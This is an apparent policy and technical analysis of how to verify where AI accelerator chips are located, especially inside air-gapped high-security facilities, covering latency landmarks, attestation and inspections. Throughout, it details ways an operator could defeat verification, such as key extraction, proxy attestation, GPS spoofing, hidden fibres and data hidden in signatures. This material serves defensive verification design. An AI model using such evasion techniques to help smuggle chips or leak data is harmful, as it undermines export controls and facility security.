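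### The H100 prototype and the cost of landmarks

Developers have demonstrated what Avellar and Grunewald call a "rudimentary" prototype of the method on Nvidia's H100 chip. Transformer reports that the prototype's servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service for running software on Google's computers, so landmarks don't necessarily need new hardware. Neither account gives the prototype's accuracy or describes a test against an operator who was trying to cheat.

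Most accelerators can't handle the whole exchange alone. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an outline with no named author, has the server's central processor (CPU) communicate with the landmark and pass the nonce to the GPU for signing. The CPU must not be able to copy the GPU's key or use it remotely, or it could keep answering after someone had removed the GPU. According to the outline, some newer products limit the distance between the CPU and GPU by placing them close together.

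Cost estimates differ mainly because they assume different numbers of landmarks. IAPS expected in 2024 that several dozen landmarks would be enough to detect smuggling worldwide, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It estimated that each server would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, 50 servers would cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million over three years.

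Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald give the same range, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. They credit the range to Brass and Aarne, whose 2024 report gives much lower figures. Even the highest estimate is small for a company of Nvidia's size, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for connected datacenters.

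### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built its own version. In December 2025 it told Reuters that it was developing an optional monitoring service for datacenter operators. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia described a "customer-installed software agent" that uses GPU data to monitor a fleet's health, integrity and inventory. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the location feature measures communication delays between the chips and Nvidia-run servers.

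TechInformed reports that Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation and security features than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia was also considering options for older chips, which matter for coverage because smugglers have moved many H100s, which are Hopper chips.

The service appears to be Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia said in November 2026 it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use. CBS News reports that the tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs, though a single large AI datacenter can contain that many.

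The agent can report only on machines where the customer installs it, so it can't reveal undeclared chips. The requirement also applies to only some cloud providers, so it may not cover a company or government that buys chips for its own use.

### How a determined operator could cheat

The signature reliably identifies the chip only if the key has stayed on that chip. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key with specialised laboratory equipment, then put the key in another device near a landmark. That device would answer on time while the real chip worked elsewhere. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and is very difficult to remove. That difficulty would probably stop most smugglers, though perhaps not a state laboratory.

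An attacker could also take over the landmarks. In research that IAPS describes, an attacker who manipulated a third of them could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* is designed to tolerate some compromised landmarks if enough others remain reliable, but this enlarges the area of uncertainty.

The method also can't check chips that are switched off, including, as Avellar and Grunewald note, those in transit or storage. A landmark would detect only that such a chip had never started answering, or had stopped.

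IAPS concludes that even the best delay-based methods can't reliably locate every chip held by a capable adversary. Brass and Aarne still favour using them and compare them to a spam filter, which is useful even if some spam gets through.

### What the air gap removes

In an SL5 facility, an outside landmark can't send a nonce to the chip or receive the signature over a network. Someone could carry the nonce in on a disk and bring the signature out, which might help identify the chip. But this would take minutes or hours, and any round trip longer than 200 milliseconds is consistent with every location on Earth.

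RAND's alternative design, which uses data diodes, doesn't help much either. A single outward diode could carry the chip's reply but not the landmark's nonce. Two diodes facing opposite directions could in principle carry both, but the operator would want to inspect anything that crossed the boundary. A one-second inspection would make the timing worthless, and the outside verifier couldn't safely subtract that second without knowing the inspection always took one second.

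An operator might be able to run an agent like Fleet Intelligence inside the air gap and keep its inventory records locally. Nvidia's servers could not time the replies, so the output would be the operator's own record of where the chips were.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning built into a chip among the main approaches to tracking. This approach doesn't require the chip to transmit anything, but the signals it receives are already very weak at ground level. The main civilian signal of GPS, the US satellite system, has a specified minimum outdoors of about −128.5 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

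The 100 decibels of shielding around Weight Enclave racks would reduce the GPS signal to −228.5 dBm, or 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶ watts. At the frequency GPS uses, that is about one photon every 74 seconds. Very sensitive commercial receivers can follow a signal down to roughly −167 dBm, so the remaining signal would be more than a million times too weak. About 40 decibels of shielding would be enough to make the signal too weak for such a receiver.

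An antenna on the roof, with a cable to the chip, would get the signal past the shielding, but the receiver would calculate the antenna's position instead of the chip's. The cable delays the signals from all the satellites equally, and the receiver treats an equal delay as an error in its own clock. An operator could therefore leave the antenna on the declared building and run the cable to a chip somewhere else.

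An operator could also feed the receiver false signals. IAPS cites a GPS spoofing demonstration that cost about $200. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests authenticated signals from Galileo, the European satellite system, could help near borders. Authentication makes forged signals easier to detect, but genuine signals relayed from a roof antenna would still give the antenna's position rather than the chip's.

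### A landmark inside the SL5 Network

Machines inside the air gap can still exchange messages, so a landmark within the SL5 Network could time the chips. No one appears to have published a test of this. This analysis applies the SL5 draft's rules to the ordinary timing method, and its figures for delays and data rates are illustrative.

If a chip's signed reply to a landmark in the same building takes 0.3 milliseconds, the chip is within 30 km by fibre, or 45 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply from another SL5 Network site 500 km away would take at least 5 milliseconds by fibre, or 3.3 milliseconds at the vacuum speed. Timing from the local landmark could therefore easily distinguish the two sites, but not the declared building from the one next door.

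A landmark at the distant site would be much less useful. Even a perfect measurement would only place the chip within a 500 km circle, and encryption would make the circle larger. With two encryptors at each end of the link, a round trip passes through encryptors at least eight times. If each pass took 50 microseconds, eight passes would add 0.4 milliseconds, or 40 km by fibre. The verifier should not subtract this delay unless it can be sure that the operator hasn't installed faster encryptors.

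The encryptors might also stop working. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how to provide backups for "fail-closed" encryptors, which block all traffic when they fail. Until the operator repaired the link, a distant landmark would receive no replies from any chip at the site, just as it would if the building were empty.

The cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave is also a problem, because at one megabit per second a ten-kilobyte attestation would take 80 milliseconds to cross the boundary, which corresponds to 8,000 km by fibre. The operator could send the full attestation separately and time only a short signature. A 64-byte signature would still take about half a millisecond, or 51 km, and the address information in each message would add to that.

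Putting the landmark inside the enclave would avoid the cap, but the operator would have to test and sign the landmark's software. The operator would also have to accept another device close to the model weights, and would reasonably want to examine the device first.

#### Who controls the landmark

Delay and bandwidth limits make the measurement less precise, but an operator-owned landmark could make it meaningless. The operator could alter the landmark's clock or edit its records. It could also move the landmark and the chips to another country together, without tampering with the equipment, and replies would arrive as quickly as before.

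The usual defences against dishonest landmarks don't work well here. *BFT-PoLoc* can tolerate some dishonest landmarks, but the suspect might own all of them. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests running landmarks in secure hardware that can attest to the software it runs. This would make it harder to change the measuring program, but the attestation would still be valid if someone moved the machine.

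A landmark owned by the verifier would give stronger evidence, but the operator would have to be confident that it wouldn't leak secrets. The device could use a wired connection and have no radio, as the draft requires, and the operator could inspect it before installation. The verifier would still need to know that the operator hadn't altered the device during or after the inspection, and the results would have to leave the building by a route the air gap allowed.

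Someone must also prove where the landmark is. For connected landmarks, a verifier can look for readings that conflict with the others. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* used 169 internet measuring stations, and the delay measured from one was impossibly short for its registered location. The paper attributes this to a wrong entry for the station's position, and its method discarded the station because its reading conflicted with the rest.

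An isolated site might have only one or two landmarks, too few for a reliable majority to reveal a mistake. The landmarks could measure the distances between themselves by timing messages to each other, but a group of machines arranged the same way would get the same results in any country. Someone the verifier trusts would have to visit the landmark, confirm its location and secure it so that the operator couldn't move it unnoticed. That person could check the chips during the same visit, so the landmark would mainly be useful afterwards, when nobody from the verifier was there.

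The facility's owner has fewer of these problems, because it already knows where its landmark is and has no reason to deceive itself. IAPS suggests that a sudden change in a chip's reply time could show that someone has moved it, though network changes can also alter the reply time. An owner could use this to detect that a chip had been moved to another site, provided the insiders who moved it didn't also control the landmark. An export regulator or a rival state would need an independent landmark to reach the same conclusion.

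### Narrowing the location to one building

An ordinary signed reply is too slow for a verifier who needs to know which building a chip is in. If the next building is 100 metres away, a signal takes 1 microsecond to get there and back by fibre, or about 0.67 microseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum. The verifier must therefore know the processing time to within a fraction of a microsecond.

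Computing a digital signature typically takes tens of microseconds on a fast processor, and can take milliseconds on a small security processor. If the signing time varies by 10 microseconds, the uncertainty in the chip's distance is 1 km by fibre. The CPU, network card and switches add delays that change with load. Averaging many readings would reduce the error from random variation, but would not stop an operator from replacing a slow component with a faster one.

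Distance-bounding protocols deal with this by taking the signature out of the timed exchange. Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced the idea in their 1993 paper *Distance-Bounding Protocols*. Applied to a chip, their protocol would work as follows:

1. The chip chooses *k* secret random bits, *m*₁ to *m*ₖ, and sends the verifier a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the bits without revealing them.
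2. The verifier sends a random bit, *a*ᵢ. The chip immediately replies with *b*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ ⊕ *m*ᵢ, where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier times the reply, and the two repeat this step for all *k* bits.
3. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange. The verifier checks the commitment, the replies and the signature.

Only the second step has to be fast. A simple circuit can combine two bits in a few nanoseconds, and an uncertainty of 10 nanoseconds corresponds to just 1 metre by fibre. The signature in the third step can be slow.

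A chip that is too far away would have to send each reply before it received the verifier's bit, so it would have to guess the bit. Each guess has a one-half chance of being right, so the chip's chance of passing all *k* rounds is (1/2)ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn proposed a simpler version in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (2005), for the cheap radio tags used in access cards. The tag and the verifier share a secret key. Before the timed exchange, they use the key and fresh nonces to calculate two lists of *n* bits. The verifier then sends a random bit to select a list, and the tag immediately replies with the next bit from that list. The tag doesn't have to sign anything at the end, because the verifier can calculate the correct replies itself.

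This version is easier to cheat. For example, a relay near the verifier could question the real tag in advance, guessing which list the verifier will choose. It guesses the right list half the time, and when it is wrong it still has an even chance of guessing the answer, so it succeeds in three-quarters of the rounds. Its chance of passing all n rounds is (3/4)ⁿ, and getting that below one in a million takes 49 rounds instead of 20. The extra rounds take almost no time. A bigger drawback for AI chips is the shared key, because a verifier who holds it could impersonate the chip. Two states that distrusted each other would probably prefer a signature, which the verifier can check but not forge.

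Neither protocol shows where the main processing circuits are if the operator can separate them from the circuit that answers. The protocols also don't stop a chip from sharing its secret bits with a device near the verifier, which could handle the fast exchange while the distant chip supplied the signature. The answering circuit would need to be inside the accelerator and controlled by firmware that keeps the bits secret, and the verifier would have to check that firmware.

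The SL5 draft doesn't require such a circuit, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers who want new security features must approach chip makers early in a chip's design. Sending messages through the server's CPU and ordinary network equipment would bring back the delays the protocol is meant to avoid.

If chip makers built the circuit, an inspector could plug a timing instrument directly into a server and run the protocol. A reply within a few tens of nanoseconds would show that the server was not relaying the challenge to a chip in another building. The inspector would still have to confirm that the chip was on the operator's list.

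## Checking a chip's identity without an outside connection

An air gap stops an outside verifier from timing a chip's replies, but the chip can still prove its identity. A courier can carry a nonce in and bring the signed reply out, because the signature stays valid in transit. Offline attestation means checking that reply against stored certificates and reference values, without contacting the manufacturer. The usual software contacts the manufacturer, so an isolated site has to replace those connections with files, which go out of date.

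No one appears to have published a test of attestation inside an SL5 facility, so applying the manufacturers' procedures to one involves some inference. The data sizes used here are illustrative.

### Where Nvidia's check needs a connection

A check of an Nvidia datacenter GPU has six parts:

1. Nvidia builds a device identity key into the GPU. This key vouches for an attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports.
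2. The checking software collects the public halves of both keys. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI workloads, explains that they form a chain with certificates obtained through the GPU's driver. The software follows the chain up to Nvidia.
3. The software gives the GPU a nonce to include in its report.
4. The GPU returns signed measurements of its firmware and driver, in a format from SPDM, an industry protocol that hardware components use to identify themselves. The software checks the signature and the nonce.
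5. The software compares the measurements with reference values, which Nvidia publishes in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). It normally downloads these from Nvidia.
6. The software asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, for example because someone stole a key. The server uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) and answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

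The software accepts the chip only if the signature on the nonce followed by the measurements is valid under the chip's public key, the measurements match the reference values, and the certificates for the public key and the reference values are both good. The software can check the signature with arithmetic alone. It also needs current reference values and revocation status from Nvidia, which an isolated site has to bring in without an outside connection.

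| Part of the check | Normally contacts Nvidia? | What someone carries in instead | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | No | Nothing | Only if someone extracts the key |
| Certificate chain | No | Nvidia's root certificate, once | A certificate expires, or Nvidia adopts a new root |
| Nonce | No | A new nonce from the verifier | After one use |
| Signed measurements | No | Nothing | When the verifier issues a new nonce |
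| Reference values | Yes | RIM files for the installed firmware and driver | The operator installs a new version, or Nvidia withdraws an old one |
| Revocation status | Yes | Signed status answers | The answer's validity period ends, or Nvidia revokes the certificate sooner |

### Running Nvidia's check behind an air gap

Nvidia calls its on-site checking program a "local verifier". The name is confusing here because the program may run on the operator's own computer, and the operator is the party under suspicion.

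Nvidia's documents are also inconsistent about whether the program needs a network. Nvidia's *Integration Options* describes local attestation as suitable for air-gapped environments, with "zero network dependencies after initial setup", but a table in the same document rates its network dependency as "medium". The table seems closer to the truth. According to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the program collects and compares the evidence locally but still uses Nvidia's RIM and OCSP services. It could not reach either service from inside an air gap.

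Nvidia sells a product for this situation, called Trust Outpost, and rates its network dependency as "none". Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* explains that Trust Outpost runs on the customer's premises and keeps copies of the RIM and OCSP data. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get the product. Updates to the copies still have to come from outside, so at an SL5 facility someone would have to carry them in and pass them through the operator's security checks.

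Reference values for a particular driver remain correct for as long as the operator runs that driver, which could be months in a facility that rarely changes its software. Nvidia's server supplies a "last updated" date but no instructions on how long to keep a copy, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards.

Stored revocation data can become outdated before it expires. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, an OCSP answer includes the time the server produced it and the period for which it is valid. Suppose a facility stores a "good" answer on Monday that is valid until Friday, and Nvidia revokes the certificate on Tuesday. The facility could go on accepting the chip for three days. A connected client can put a nonce in its OCSP request to confirm that the answer is new, but a stored answer can't contain a nonce chosen after the answer was produced.

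An operator that requested the status of 20,000 GPU certificates would also be giving Nvidia a list of its chips. Nvidia's *Releases* shows that the service covers the certificates of individual H100 GPUs as well as those behind the reference values. Nvidia might welcome the list as a verifier, but the operator of a secret facility might not want to share it.

### AMD processors in an isolated site

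A server's CPU can also need attestation. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected environment in the CPU. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, shields a virtual machine from the rest of the server and produces signed reports about that virtual machine.

Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a security software company's guide to its own product, describes the offline procedure. The isolated server produces a descriptor that identifies the certificates it needs. Someone takes the descriptor to a connected computer, downloads the certificates from AMD and brings them back. The server then sends the certificates with each report, so the checking software doesn't have to request them.

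In an SL5 facility, the descriptor would be information leaving the protected network. The operator could probably avoid this by collecting the certificates while it tests new servers, before they join the network. It might have to collect them again later, because processors' attestation keys change with each update to their security-critical firmware (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

AMD publishes one revocation list for each processor family. Someone downloads the whole list, so AMD learns which family the site uses but not which processors. Anjuna's software does not approve a report without a current list. It also rejects any list that lacks AMD's signature, has expired or is older than the one it already has.

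By default, the software discards a revocation list after 24 hours, which would require a daily delivery. The operator can change this limit, or turn it off and use each list until AMD's expiry date. A dishonest operator would prefer an old list if a newer one revoked one of its keys, and the software can't detect that a newer list exists. An emergency setting can also suspend revocation checks. An outside verifier should therefore supply the list and confirm that this setting is off.

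### What a valid answer proves

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results of a GPU check, such as whether the nonce matches and whether the measurements agree with the reference values. If every result is good, the verifier knows that a key certified by Nvidia signed the nonce after the verifier issued it, that the GPU reported approved firmware, and that Nvidia had not revoked the key when it produced the stored status answer.

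The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case carried serial-number stickers, according to Avellar and Grunewald, but without working chips they couldn't have signed a nonce.

A valid answer still doesn't show where the key was. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how an operator can exploit this with a proxy attack, in which one machine receives the challenge and another, perhaps in a different country, answers it. The checking software finds nothing wrong because every signature is genuine.

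### A nonce carried in by courier

Suppose an export regulator wants to check 20,000 GPUs at an air-gapped site. At 9:00 on Monday, the regulator generates a random 256-bit nonce and gives it to a courier, who delivers it to the operator. Each GPU signs the nonce, and the courier returns with the signatures before 9:00 on Tuesday. One nonce is enough for all the GPUs because each signs with a different key.

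If the signatures are valid, each key signed the nonce at some point during those 24 hours. But the operator can send the nonce anywhere. A fibre link could carry it to a chip 10,000 km away and return the signature in about a tenth of a second. The operator might not even need a network. A 256-bit nonce is 64 characters in hexadecimal, short enough to read out over the phone. An employee could also put it on a memory stick, fly for ten hours, have the missing chips sign it, and fly back before the 24 hours are up.

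The operator could do all this without breaching the air gap. The courier hands over the nonce and collects the replies outside the protected network, where the operator has ordinary phones and internet access, so the replies may never have been inside that network. Even a perfectly enforced air gap would therefore not make the courier's test better evidence of location.

Having a courier deliver the nonce shows that the chip's response is fresh, but it gives evidence of the chip's location only if the verifier controls the nonce's whole path. For that, the courier would have to act as an inspector. They could keep the nonce sealed in the verifier's own device until the device is connected directly to a server in the declared building. They would also have to stop the server from passing the nonce on, either by disconnecting its other links or by setting a response deadline too short for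 a relay.

If the chip's owner trusts its own air gap and generates the nonce inside the protected network, a valid reply is good evidence that the chip is still connected to that network. But the chip could have moved to another site on the same network, and an insider with a hidden link could defeat the test.

#### Getting the nonce past security

The operator also has reason to worry about the nonce, because it comes from outside. The SL5 draft requires the operator to hold all external data in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until automated screening clears it. Staff review anything the screening flags. A random number looks the same as a short encrypted message, so neither the screening software nor the staff could tell whether the verifier had hidden a command in the nonce.

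The two sides could solve this by choosing the nonce together. The verifier supplies a random number *a*. The operator then chooses a random number *b* in the staging area and calculates *n* = H(*a* ‖ *b*), where H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable output. Only *n* goes into the protected network. The verifier can't choose *n* to carry a message because it doesn't know *b* beforehand, and the operator can't prepare the answers before it receives *a*. The operator then gives *b* to the verifier so it can calculate *n* and check the signatures.

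### Getting the results out

The checking software can run inside the facility or on the verifier's own computer. If the complete signed reports leave the site, the verifier can check them against the latest reference values and revocation data, and nobody has to carry that data into the facility. If the reports stay inside, the verifier receives less information and has to trust whoever ran the check.

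Complete reports from 20,000 chips, at ten kilobytes each, would total 200 megabytes. Shorter records of 100 bytes per chip, with 64 bytes for a signature and 36 for the chip's identity and result, would total 2 megabytes. The verifier could still check the signatures if all the chips signed the same measurements and the operator sent one copy of them. A one-line summary such as "Site A: 19,998 of 20,000 passed" takes 31 bytes.

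A 2-megabyte file would take only 16 seconds to cross even a Weight Enclave boundary capped at one megabit per second, so bandwidth isn't the problem. The owner's concern is what else the file could contain. It has room for 62,500 encryption keys of 256 bits (32 bytes) each. The results also show which chips the site has, and complete reports identify the chips' firmware, which could help an attacker look for known flaws.

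#### Paper or removable media

The operator can write the results to a disc and have its staff review them before handing over the disc. Reviewers can confirm that every record has the right length and format, but they can't tell whether a signature hides data. Many signature schemes use a random value each time, and malicious software could choose that value to conceal a few bytes of stolen data in each signature, or tens of kilobytes across 20,000 signatures.

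Paper is easier to review and can't carry a virus back into the building. But it is practical only for short results, because 2 megabytes printed in hexadecimal would fill more than 1,300 pages at 3,000 characters a page.

#### A data diode

A diode, which RAND's design allows but the SL5 draft appears to forbid, could send results out every day without a courier. Nothing could come in through the diode, but the owner would still have to control what went out, and a person might not look at each file first.

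A data diode works in only one direction, so it can't carry a round-trip timing test. The verifier could leave a year's supply of nonces at the site, but the operator could have the chips sign them all on the first day, ship the chips abroad and release one set of signatures each day.

Timing only the outward trip doesn't work either. The verifier would have to compare the arrival time with a departure time recorded inside the facility, where the operator controls the clock. A message from a chip 5,000 km away takes at least 25 milliseconds by fibre. If the operator recorded the message's departure 25 milliseconds late, the chip would seem to be very close to the verifier.

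#### A pass or fail with a count

The owner would probably prefer to release only the summary. A count between 0 and 20,000 conveys less than 15 bits. An insider who controlled the count could in theory leak a 256-bit key over 18 reports, but the number of missing chips would change wildly between reports, which would raise questions.

If the verifier receives only a count of genuine chips, a dishonest operator could type "20,000 passed" without running any check, so the verifier would need to watch the check or have it run on equipment it trusts. The verifier also needs a list of the chips declared at each site, because otherwise an operator could use the same 20,000 GPUs to pass the test for two buildings.

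A possible compromise is to keep the complete reports inside and release the summary with a 32-byte hash of them. Changing the reports would change the hash, so an inspector could check on the next visit that they were the originals. This would deter false summaries only if the inspector was likely to come. The owner would also have to accept the risk that someone could leak an encryption key in place of the hash, since a key can also be 32 random-looking bytes.

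### When physical access exposes the key

All of this assumes the secret key is still inside the chip. Academic work from 2025 and 2026 has made that assumption less safe for some server processors. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built equipment for less than $1,000 that observes traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, and could then sign false reports that passed Intel's checks. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

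On an AMD processor, the researchers recovered keys from a program running inside the protected environment, but they don't report extracting AMD's attestation key. For Nvidia, they presented a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as if it came from their own, without extracting a key from the GPU. This is just as troubling for a location verifier as an extracted key, because it shows that an attestation from one machine can be passed off as another's.

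The manufacturers mostly replied that their products aren't meant to resist such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise leaves Intel's position unchanged. Intel had already acknowledged that two earlier physical attacks on systems with older memory could reach attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the underlying encryption in existing processors with an update.

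AMD has since responded differently to another physical attack, issuing firmware fixes even though it considers this one out of scope too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the processor's security component. AMD issued most of the fixes months before it published the flaw in August 2026. An air-gapped operator would have to carry in the new firmware, and possibly new certificates and reference values.

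The manufacturers' position is reasonable for their usual customers, who rent servers in a guarded building and mainly fear malicious software. But in location verification, the party suspected of cheating owns the building. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a paper on checking proprietary software without disclosing it, warns against giving physical access to any party with an incentive to cheat and recommends a neutral host such as a cloud company. An SL5 operator can't easily hand its most sensitive hardware to a neutral host, and a rival state might not accept that any host was neutral.

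Sakurai points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the processor it came from, so a smuggler could use it to impersonate only that processor. To remove 1,000 declared processors and still pass their identity checks, the smuggler would need 1,000 keys. The extraction equipment is reusable, but the smuggler would have to repeat the work on each machine without damaging it.

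A valid signature therefore now shows only that someone has the key, and the verifier needs separate grounds for believing that the key is still in its chip. Those grounds are somewhat stronger for GPUs than for CPUs, since none of these published attacks extracted an Nvidia GPU's key. Revoking stolen keys offers limited protection because the manufacturer must first learn of the theft, and an isolated site receives the revocation notice even later.

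### Tying a chip to its owner or server

Several proposals try to compensate by certifying who controls a machine. In Sakurai's design, an organisation reads the permanent identifier of each processor it manages and signs a certificate containing that identifier. Anyone checking an attestation report can then confirm that its identifier appears in one of the organisation's certificates. The organisation can also revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the manufacturer.

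This works well offline because the extra check uses only files, and the check takes about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai's prototype supports processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, although the Arm tests used an emulator. The prototype doesn't cover GPUs, but the same approach should work for any chip with a permanent identifier and a signed report.

The certificate shows that the organisation once registered the machine. Sakurai assumes that the organisation guards its buildings and buys from reliable suppliers, which an owner can reasonably assume about itself. A regulator would be relying on the operator's own signed claim, unless the regulator's inspectors signed the certificates after seeing the chips. Even an inspector's certificate would remain valid if the chip left the building the next day.

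Rezabek and colleagues add a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that identifies the server as a whole. Their method links the processor's report to a statement from the TPM, so that an operator can't combine reports from two different machines. They tested it on Google's cloud. The method depends on the cloud company having certified the TPM and having no reason to cheat. An operator under inspection does have a reason to cheat, and could also move the entire server with its TPM still attached.

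The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations, relies less on any one company. According to Sakurai, members may witness a machine in person, and a majority must approve each addition to the registry. This arrangement could suit states that distrust each other. However, some of its methods, such as tamper-evident radio tags, would not suit a Red Zone because the draft bans wireless devices.

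A platform certificate is a list of a server's components that the server's manufacturer signs and ties to the server's TPM. The list can include the components' models and serial numbers. The operator can compare it with the hardware on arrival and notice if someone swapped a GPU during delivery. A component could report a false serial number, so each GPU should also sign a nonce. If a technician later replaces a faulty GPU, someone has to sign a record of the change, or the next check will flag the repair as a possible theft.

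## Inspecting the chips inside the facility

A signed reply is evidence of a chip's location only if the verifier controls the nonce's whole path, and the surest way to control it is to send inspectors into the building. The air gap helps inspectors inside the building because it blocks communication with chips elsewhere, just as it blocks communication with a distant landmark server.

### What an air gap can prove

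Suppose an inspector inside a building gives a chip a fresh nonce and receives a valid signature ten seconds later. If no link leaves the building, the chip that signed must be inside, because the nonce couldn't have reached a chip anywhere else. On a connected site, the signature wouldn't prove anything about location, because a chip anywhere on Earth could reply within ten seconds.

The argument depends on four conditions:

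- Nobody outside knew the nonce before the inspector released it.
- No cable, radio signal or other link crossed the perimeter during the test.
- Nobody had time to carry the nonce out and bring a signature back.
- The signing key is still in its chip.

The inspector can meet the first condition by generating the nonce on the spot. For the second, inspectors have to search the walls for cables. The inspector can meet the third by setting a deadline of a few seconds. A wristwatch is accurate enough for this, whereas a timing test that could single out one building would need a more precise clock. The fourth depends on how well the hardware protects its key.

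The air gap also has to hold only during the test, so it doesn't matter if the building was connected to the internet before then. This argument is an inference from the SL5 draft's rules, and no one appears to have published it for AI chips or tested it.

### An air gap maintained by the suspect

The air gap is the weak point because the operator maintains it. SL5 is designed to stop outsiders from breaking in, but an operator with missing chips would have a reason to run a cable out. A coated optical fibre is about a quarter of a millimetre thick and could be hidden inside a power cable.

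The hidden link wouldn't have to be fast. A 256-bit nonce and a 512-bit signature total 768 bits, which would take less than a second to send at one kilobit per second. Crude signalling over the building's power wiring might therefore be enough. A deadline of a tenth of a second would rule out links slower than about 7.7 kilobits per second, but not a fibre.

Some SL5 protections make the search easier. Thiergart and colleagues require every opening for power, cooling and fire suppression to preserve the integrity of the Red Zone's perimeter. Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone must run through hardened conduit or alarmed carriers. Inspectors can therefore start from a drawing of the permitted openings and treat any others as suspicious. The shielding would also weaken the signal from a hidden radio, but a sensitive receiver close by could still pick it up. A one-watt transmitter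 behind 100 decibels of shielding would leak a ten-billionth of a watt.

#### When the network covers several sites

An SL5 Network that covers buildings A and B has a legitimate link between them. While that link is working, a valid reply in building A proves only that the chip is somewhere on the network. The operator could keep all the chips in B and fill A with equipment that relays the nonces to them. Sending inspectors to both buildings at once would confirm the total number of chips but not how many are in each.

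The simplest remedy is for the operator to unplug the link while the inspectors watch. For a Weight Enclave, which must be in a single facility, this link is the interface to the rest of the network. Work that depends on the connection would stop until the test was over.

Inspectors can also shrink the perimeter to a single server's case by having a technician unplug everything from the server except its power cable and the inspector's own cable. The inspector can then see everything that crosses the perimeter. A filter on the power cable would block signals sent through the wiring.

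Isolating every server in this way would take too long, but inspectors could combine the two methods. They would first disconnect the building and send a nonce to all 20,000 chips at once. Missing chips with no hidden link would fail to answer. The inspectors would then isolate a random sample of servers and challenge them again. A server that had been passing nonces to a distant chip would now fail, because it could no longer reach that chip.

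### Before the inspectors go in

Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for inspecting exported chips at ordinary datacenters. The company first submits its export licence, a list of chips with serial numbers, a rack map, shipping and receiving records, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors.

An SL5 operator would hesitate to upload a rack map to a government website. It could instead keep the chip list and rack map inside the facility and give the verifier a cryptographic hash of them beforehand, with a random number mixed in so that nobody could guess the contents from the hash. On arrival, the inspectors would check that the documents matched the hash. This would prevent the operator from removing a missing chip from the list after learning that the inspectors wanted to see that chip.

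The facility could still claim to have shipped that chip elsewhere the day before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests requiring facilities to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them, so that they can't always use this excuse.

Baker also recommends inspecting at random times and on short notice. Under the usual nuclear safeguards agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to give 24 hours' notice of some inspections, and stronger agreements later cut this to two hours. In 24 hours an operator could bring 25 missing servers back by truck from another city. Two hours would leave much less time to fetch and reinstall them, but the operator would have to vet the inspectors well before any visit.

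#### Inspectors as an insider threat

The operator has good reason to worry about who the inspectors are. One from a rival state might be an intelligence officer, and even an honest one would learn the building's layout.

Inspectors given the operator's highest clearance, SenL-5, might find it hard to report freely to another government, because SenL-5 staff accept intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after they leave the job. It would probably be better to treat inspectors as escorted visitors, though this would take a lot of staff. Six inspectors working in pairs would need at least three SenL-5 escorts, and perhaps six if the operator applied the two-person rule to each pair.

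The operator can reduce the risk of letting inspectors near the equipment by having its own technicians handle the hardware while the inspectors watch. It can also erase the protected model from a server before the inspectors approach, because a chip doesn't need the model to sign a nonce. Baker points out that states accepted the risk of letting inspectors near sensitive equipment in nuclear arms control.

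Each side should check the other's credentials at the entrance. The inspectors should check the company's representatives against the list of names submitted in advance and refuse last-minute substitutes.

### Checking the building and watching the doors

The inspectors next compare the building with its drawings. The IAEA uses this technique, called design information verification, to look for hidden rooms and undeclared changes. At an SL5 site, inspectors would also follow each cable that crosses the perimeter and watch the operator disconnect the links to other sites.

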